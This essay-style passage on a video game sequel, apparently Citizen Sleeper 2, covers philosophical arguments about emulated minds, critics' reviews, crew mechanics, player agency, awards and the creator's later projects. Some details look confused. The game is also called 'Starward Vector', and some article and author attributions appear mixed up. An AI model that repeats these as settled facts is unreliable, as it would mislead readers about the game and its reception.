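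When a player imagines smelling the air on a space station, the experience is the player's own, but afterwards they can't seriously doubt that the Sleeper smells it too. A good enough writer could create the same impression about a thermostat. In the first game, some AIs wonder whether they are sentient or only complicated machines that pretend to be, and the bounty hunter Ethan regards the Sleeper as a mere machine. To the player he is obviously wrong, though nothing in the story refutes him.

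Chalmers would also say that Ethan is wrong. He imagines replacing the neurons in someone's brain one at a time with chips that do exactly what each neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If their consciousness disappears along the way, it must either vanish when a single neuron is replaced, which seems arbitrary, or fade gradually while the person still sincerely reports vivid experiences they no longer have. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that their consciousness stays intact. The finished machine would then be conscious, and so would any other with the same organisation.

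This supports the Sleeper's case only if the copying preserves that organisation. Essen-Arp's process loses most of the original's memories, and Parrish points out that nobody knows exactly what else the company altered. Memory loss alone wouldn't make a Sleeper unconscious, since people with severe amnesia are conscious.

John Searle denied that organisation was enough to produce a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a man operating a huge system of water pipes whose valves correspond to the connections between neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes produce the right answers in Chinese, but Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand the language. He argues that a computer could simulate a brain without producing a mind, just as it can simulate a rainstorm without getting anybody wet.

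Chalmers has the stronger argument, because Searle relies so heavily on how unlikely it seems that the pipes could understand Chinese. Judged by its appearance, a brain seems unlikely to understand it too. Still, nobody has a test that would settle the dispute, and a Sleeper who felt nothing might flee Essen-Arp just as one with feelings would.

Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) proposes that people in that position assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. Sandberg applies this rule even to simulated laboratory animals, which he thinks researchers should spare pain as they would real ones. A Sleeper's original was a human being who could suffer and resent captivity, so if Essen-Arp had followed the rule, it would not have woken the first Sleeper. To justify going ahead, the company would have to be sure that Searle's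 objection applied to its frames. Searle himself allowed that an artificial machine could think if it reproduced the causal powers of a brain.

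## How critics received the game, 2025 to 2026

Most reviewers took for granted that the Sleeper was a person and wrote mainly about other things, such as work, illness and the crew. They liked the game a lot. Its average review score on Metacritic is 86 out of 100 on PC, 90 on PlayStation 5 and 85 on Xbox. On OpenCritic its average is 87, and 99% of critics recommend it. Eurogamer and VG247 gave it full marks, Game Informer 9.5 out of 10, IGN 8 out of 10 and PC Gamer 80 out of 100. Bea, writing for Inverse, gave it 7 out of 10, which is low for this game. The harsher complaints also came mostly from people who enjoyed it.

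### Personhood, the body and work

PCGamesN's reviewer begins by telling the reader "you are not a person" and describes Laine as something between a slave owner and an abusive ex. By the last paragraph, the reviewer is moved by "the indomitable human spirit", without having argued that the Sleeper is a person after all. The review shifts from the law's view of the Sleeper to the player's, and the reviewer evidently felt no need to explain the change.

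Rollin Bishop, in his GamesRadar review, comes closest to treating the question as open, writing that the Sleeper's "personhood remains in question throughout". Checkpoint Gaming's reviewer thought the first game had settled it. The two may have different views within the game in mind, since Laine and the law still deny that the Sleeper is a person, while Serafin never seems to doubt it. IGN's Jarrett Green praised the game's "dense webs of philosophical and existential conflict", which could include personhood among many other themes.

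Mitchell Demorest argues in Slant Magazine that the sequel is about how a human soul relates to its body, especially a body that doesn't look or work as people expect. The word "soul" comes from one of the characters. Demorest takes the soul's existence for granted and focuses on concerns about the body, which is closer to Damian Martin's own interests than Bishop's reading is.

Other critics wrote about the body rather than the soul. Kotaku's reviewer sometimes imagines a permanent self that the body merely carries, but finds this harder to believe with age. The review quotes the game's narrator, who says that everyone must deal with "the entropy of their flesh" and finds that this thought makes people less lonely. PC Gamer's print review, *My Broken Body* (2025), opens with a writer who tries not to think about their body at all. It identifies the threat in the game as the body and how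 it might change, "naturally or because of others", who would include Laine.

The Kotaku and PC Gamer reviews come close to what Damian Martin told interviewers about surgery and alienated bodies, but Kotaku's reviewer is thinking about getting old, and PC Gamer's calls the subject "the slow degradation of the body". Slow decline fits the first game's hero better than the second Sleeper, at least until the second Sleeper's frame starts to fail for good near the end. Digital Trends found "transhumanist optimism" in the game, meaning hope that technology can carry people past the limits of their bodies, though its reviewer thought this sometimes clashed with the stress of surviving. Damian Martin's own account, in which bodies mostly break, seems to contain little of that hope.

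Critics most often read the game as being about work and the solidarity that helps people get through it. Khee Hoon Chan, in TechRadar, connects the Sleeper's precarious life to the inequality that the pandemic exposed and to governments "slipping into authoritarianism". Chan points out that a player who gets ahead can use the money to pay another crew's fees, or turn down a payment that another worker owes. PopMatters' *Scarity [sic] Is Stressed in Video Game 'Citizen Sleeper II'* calls the game "scarcity the game" and traces the word "robot" to the Czech *robota*. The review translates *robota* as a mechanical body forced to labour, but the word means only the forced labour, which if anything helps the argument. The review also quotes Serafin's political advice: "Get on the inside. Organize, undermine."

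Even critics who focus mainly on other subjects mention work. Kotaku's reviewer writes of "endless gig-economy toil", and Demorest of the "wage slavery" of ice miners at Wellspring, whose shifts can in theory last forever. Demorest also describes the Spindle, a station where the only easy route is a highway for motor vehicles, so poor residents at one end struggle to reach the better jobs at the other.

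The scarcity is more convincing for some players than others, partly because of luck. PopMatters' reviewer became so tense over a roll to open a door that they bit their lip and drew blood. Kotaku's reviewer found that the jobs "never got much easier". But Bishop felt under pressure only once or twice in 13 hours on the standard difficulty, and Chan found that players could eventually earn a comfortable living. So a competent player can still escape precarity by planning, as in the first game.

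Of the critics, Elijah Gonzalez of Paste magazine gives the reading that best matches Damian Martin's statements. His article in The A.V. Club, *Citizen Sleeper 2 Shows Us How To Keep Going*, scores the game 9.2 and discusses a miners' strike that the player can help or hinder. Gonzalez also sees in the Sleeper "the anxiety of living with severe illness" where there is no healthcare. Damian Martin likewise started from insecure work and a failing body.

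### The crew and their dice

Harvey Randall, in PC Gamer, admired the characters' "complex motivations and flawless characterisation" but thought they often turned into "meatshields and dice vendors" on jobs. He also wished there were "real, proper friction" between them and the Sleeper.

Bea made much the same complaint. A crew member brings two dice to a job and may comment briefly on how it is going, but says little else unless the job concerns their own life. Crew members hardly appear on the stations, where the player can't use their dice. Bea concluded that the crew "essentially don't exist" except when the player needs something from them "or vice versa".

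Rowe was angriest about Yu-Jin, the freelancer, who lies and withholds information through most of his story. She thought everyone aboard ought to hate him, yet nobody minds except in a few scripted moments. The player can refuse to take him on, but more crew means more dice, so the rules encourage players to keep him even if they can't stand him.

This would be a minor fault in most games, but it matters more here because Essen-Arp's offence is to see a mind as a quantity of labour. A player who picks Yu-Jin for his dice risks seeing him the same way.

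The comparison has limits. Nobody owns the crew, and a captain who takes a good hacker on a hacking job is treating her no worse than an ordinary employer would. Bea also concedes, with "or vice versa", that the crew want things from the Sleeper too, and people who trade favours aren't using each other merely as means. But people also have lives that go on when nobody needs them. If Yu-Jin's shipmates barely react to him, it is hard to believe that much happens on the Rig when the Sleeper is out.

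Damian Martin told GameSpot that the story was about a "ragtag group of people on a ship" who are not all best friends and have "tension between them". They also meant some characters to join only for a while, rather than stay at the player's disposal. Randall and Rowe are therefore judging the game by its author's own aims. Rowe's example of how to handle such tension is *Mass Effect 2*, a 2010 space adventure in which two crew members fall out and the player may have to side with one. Damian Martin had called that game an "anti-reference", though they seem to have objected to its chosen hero rather than its quarrels.

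Other critics did find the tension. Kotaku's reviewer writes that the crew fight and let one another down "like any true family". PCGamesN's reviewer was late delivering a crate of spores for a soup kitchen, and they sprouted all over the cargo bay. Bliss wanted to start a mushroom farm and Serafin wanted to throw the lot into space. The player is left to settle the disagreement, which comes from the two characters' own ideas about how to live and has nothing to do with what the Sleeper needs that day.

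Chan's review is the most direct reply to Bea. Chan writes that the game does not "frame your companions as additional resources to exploit", because the prose shows them growing attached to the Sleeper, above all Serafin, whose gloom hides a deep affection. Demorest calls the crew "fully fledged characters" whose relationships with the Sleeper influence the player's decisions on jobs. Gonzalez adds that a failed job can kill crew members, and that the player can't reload an earlier save to bring them back. That gives the player a reason to fear for the crew, although the player would also miss their dice. Kotaku's reviewer was most relieved to have friends when "their fives and sixes" rescued a job.

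More of these critics found the crew convincing than didn't, but they were mostly praising the writing of individual characters, which Randall also praised, and this doesn't answer a complaint about the rules. On a job, the player spends more time using the two dice the rules provide for each crew member than reading the prose that presents the crew as people.

### How much the player decides

Rowe also complained that by the credits she found it hard to feel attached to her Sleeper, because she had had "little in the way of true freedom to decide who I am". The other players she talked to had all gone through much the same events, whereas no two people she knew had played the first game alike. Bea found the Sleeper "largely anonymous" and blamed the constant travel. On Erlin's Eye the player had to choose which neighbours to help, and those choices gradually gave the Sleeper a character,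 but in the Belt the Sleeper finishes a job and leaves.

The Sleeper has fled two owners to live as they choose. If the player has little say in those choices, the escape loses much of its point.

PopMatters' reviewer agreed that players must accept "little agency" but thought this was intentional, since bad luck and poverty leave people few options. Bishop noticed that the outcomes are all written in advance, "emulated, if you will", like the Sleeper's mind, and increasingly wondered whether that was deliberate. The idea is clever, but the outcomes of every scripted game are written in advance.

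PCGamesN's reviewer disagreed with Rowe about the facts and enjoyed being able to refuse people help or abandon an ally. The reviewer also called the Sleeper "more than just an empty vessel for the player to inhabit", which suggests a better defence. If the Sleeper is a person, perhaps the player shouldn't be free to decide who they are, because a player who could make the Sleeper into anything would control them more completely than Laine did.

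This would answer Rowe if the Sleeper had a strong character that resisted the player. But she describes a Sleeper "pulled along" by other people's stories, and even PCGamesN's reviewer calls the Sleeper nondescript. The amnesia explains some of that at the start, but not why the Sleeper should still seem like nobody in particular after a whole game of meeting people and taking risks for them.

### Amnesty's prize and the other awards

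On 24 October 2025, at an industry conference in Poznań, Amnesty International gave *Starward Vector* its Code the Rights award for Best Game. A special award went to *Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 game about androids who rebel against their human owners. Stephan Steininger reported in GamesMarket that neither winner attended the ceremony.

Code the Rights began in Poland and honours games that deal with human rights. GamesMarket (2024) reported that Amnesty and a jury of game developers chose the previous year's best game, *Baldur's Gate 3*, while an internal Amnesty jury picked the special award. TechPlugged adds that the special award is open to games of any age, so *Detroit* could win after seven years.

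Amnesty International Poland's *Amnesty International Human Rights Game Awards* lists the 2025 winners without giving the jury's reasons. Its director, Anna Błaszczak-Banasiak, says the prize is for creators who address inequality, armed conflict, migration and refugee crises. *Starward Vector* covers all of these, and would do so even if its hero were an ordinary human with a ship. Quantic Dream, the studio that made *Detroit*, describes the themes of the 2025 nominees as "exclusion, acceptance, and equality", which is closer to the Sleeper's situation. The jury may well have considered the Sleeper's legal status, but the game could have won for its depiction of refugees alone.

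The two winners are an odd pair because they treat artificial minds so differently. Accepting the award, *Detroit*'s director, David Cage, said that he used androids "as a metaphor" for difference and racism, and that scenes of them at the back of buses echoed human history. Damian Martin had rejected the word "metaphor" for the first *Citizen Sleeper*. Cage also describes his androids as a new intelligent species, a kind of mind that is illegal in Damian Martin's world. Someone who accepts the Sleeper as a person because the Sleeper's mind came from a human would need a different reason to accept Cage's androids as people.

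The game also won Best Narrative at the Indie Game Awards, which nominated it for Game of the Year. It was nominated for Best Indie Game at the Golden Joysticks but lost to *Blue Prince*, according to the Epic Games Store's list of winners. In 2026 it was nominated for role-playing game of the year at the D.I.C.E. Awards and for two BAFTAs, British Game and Game Beyond Entertainment, the second of which is for games that engage with real-world problems.

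### After the video games, 2025 to 2026

Before the sequel came out, Damian Martin promised to continue the series on the tabletop. A few months after the sequel's release, they published *Spindlejack*, a free solo game set on one of its stations. In 2026 they announced a larger tabletop game, *Citizen Sleeper: Helion Rising*. Engadget's *The creator of Citizen Sleeper 2 is making two new games* quotes a description in which each player is "a member of a crew, along with your friends", trying to make ends meet after a corporate collapse.

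Rowe had already suggested that the tabletop game would fix the sequel's main flaw, because real people would play the crew. Those players would have their own opinions about Yu-Jin. The description doesn't mention Sleepers. They may still appear in the game, but Damian Martin seems able to explain what *Citizen Sleeper* is about without them.

Damian Martin revealed *Signet City*, the other new game that Engadget had mentioned, on 7 June 2026. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Signet City is a new 'fungalpunk' RPG* that the player is a fungal parasite in a dying city. After two games about people whose bodies someone else claims, the player may now be the one making the claim. *Starward Vector* came out on Nintendo's Switch 2 on 25 June.

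*Citizen Sleeper Creator Eyes Comic and Helion Rising TTRPG* (Adventure Gamers, 2026) reported on 1 December that Damian Martin had told Eurogamer they were exploring a *Citizen Sleeper* comic and had not quite ruled out an animated series. *Citizen Sleeper może doczekać się komiksów lub serialu animowanego* (Kołodziejczyk, 2026), a Polish report of the same interview, adds that for them the series now exists outside video games. They still have no plans for a third video game, but told Eurogamer they would not "close that door" for good.
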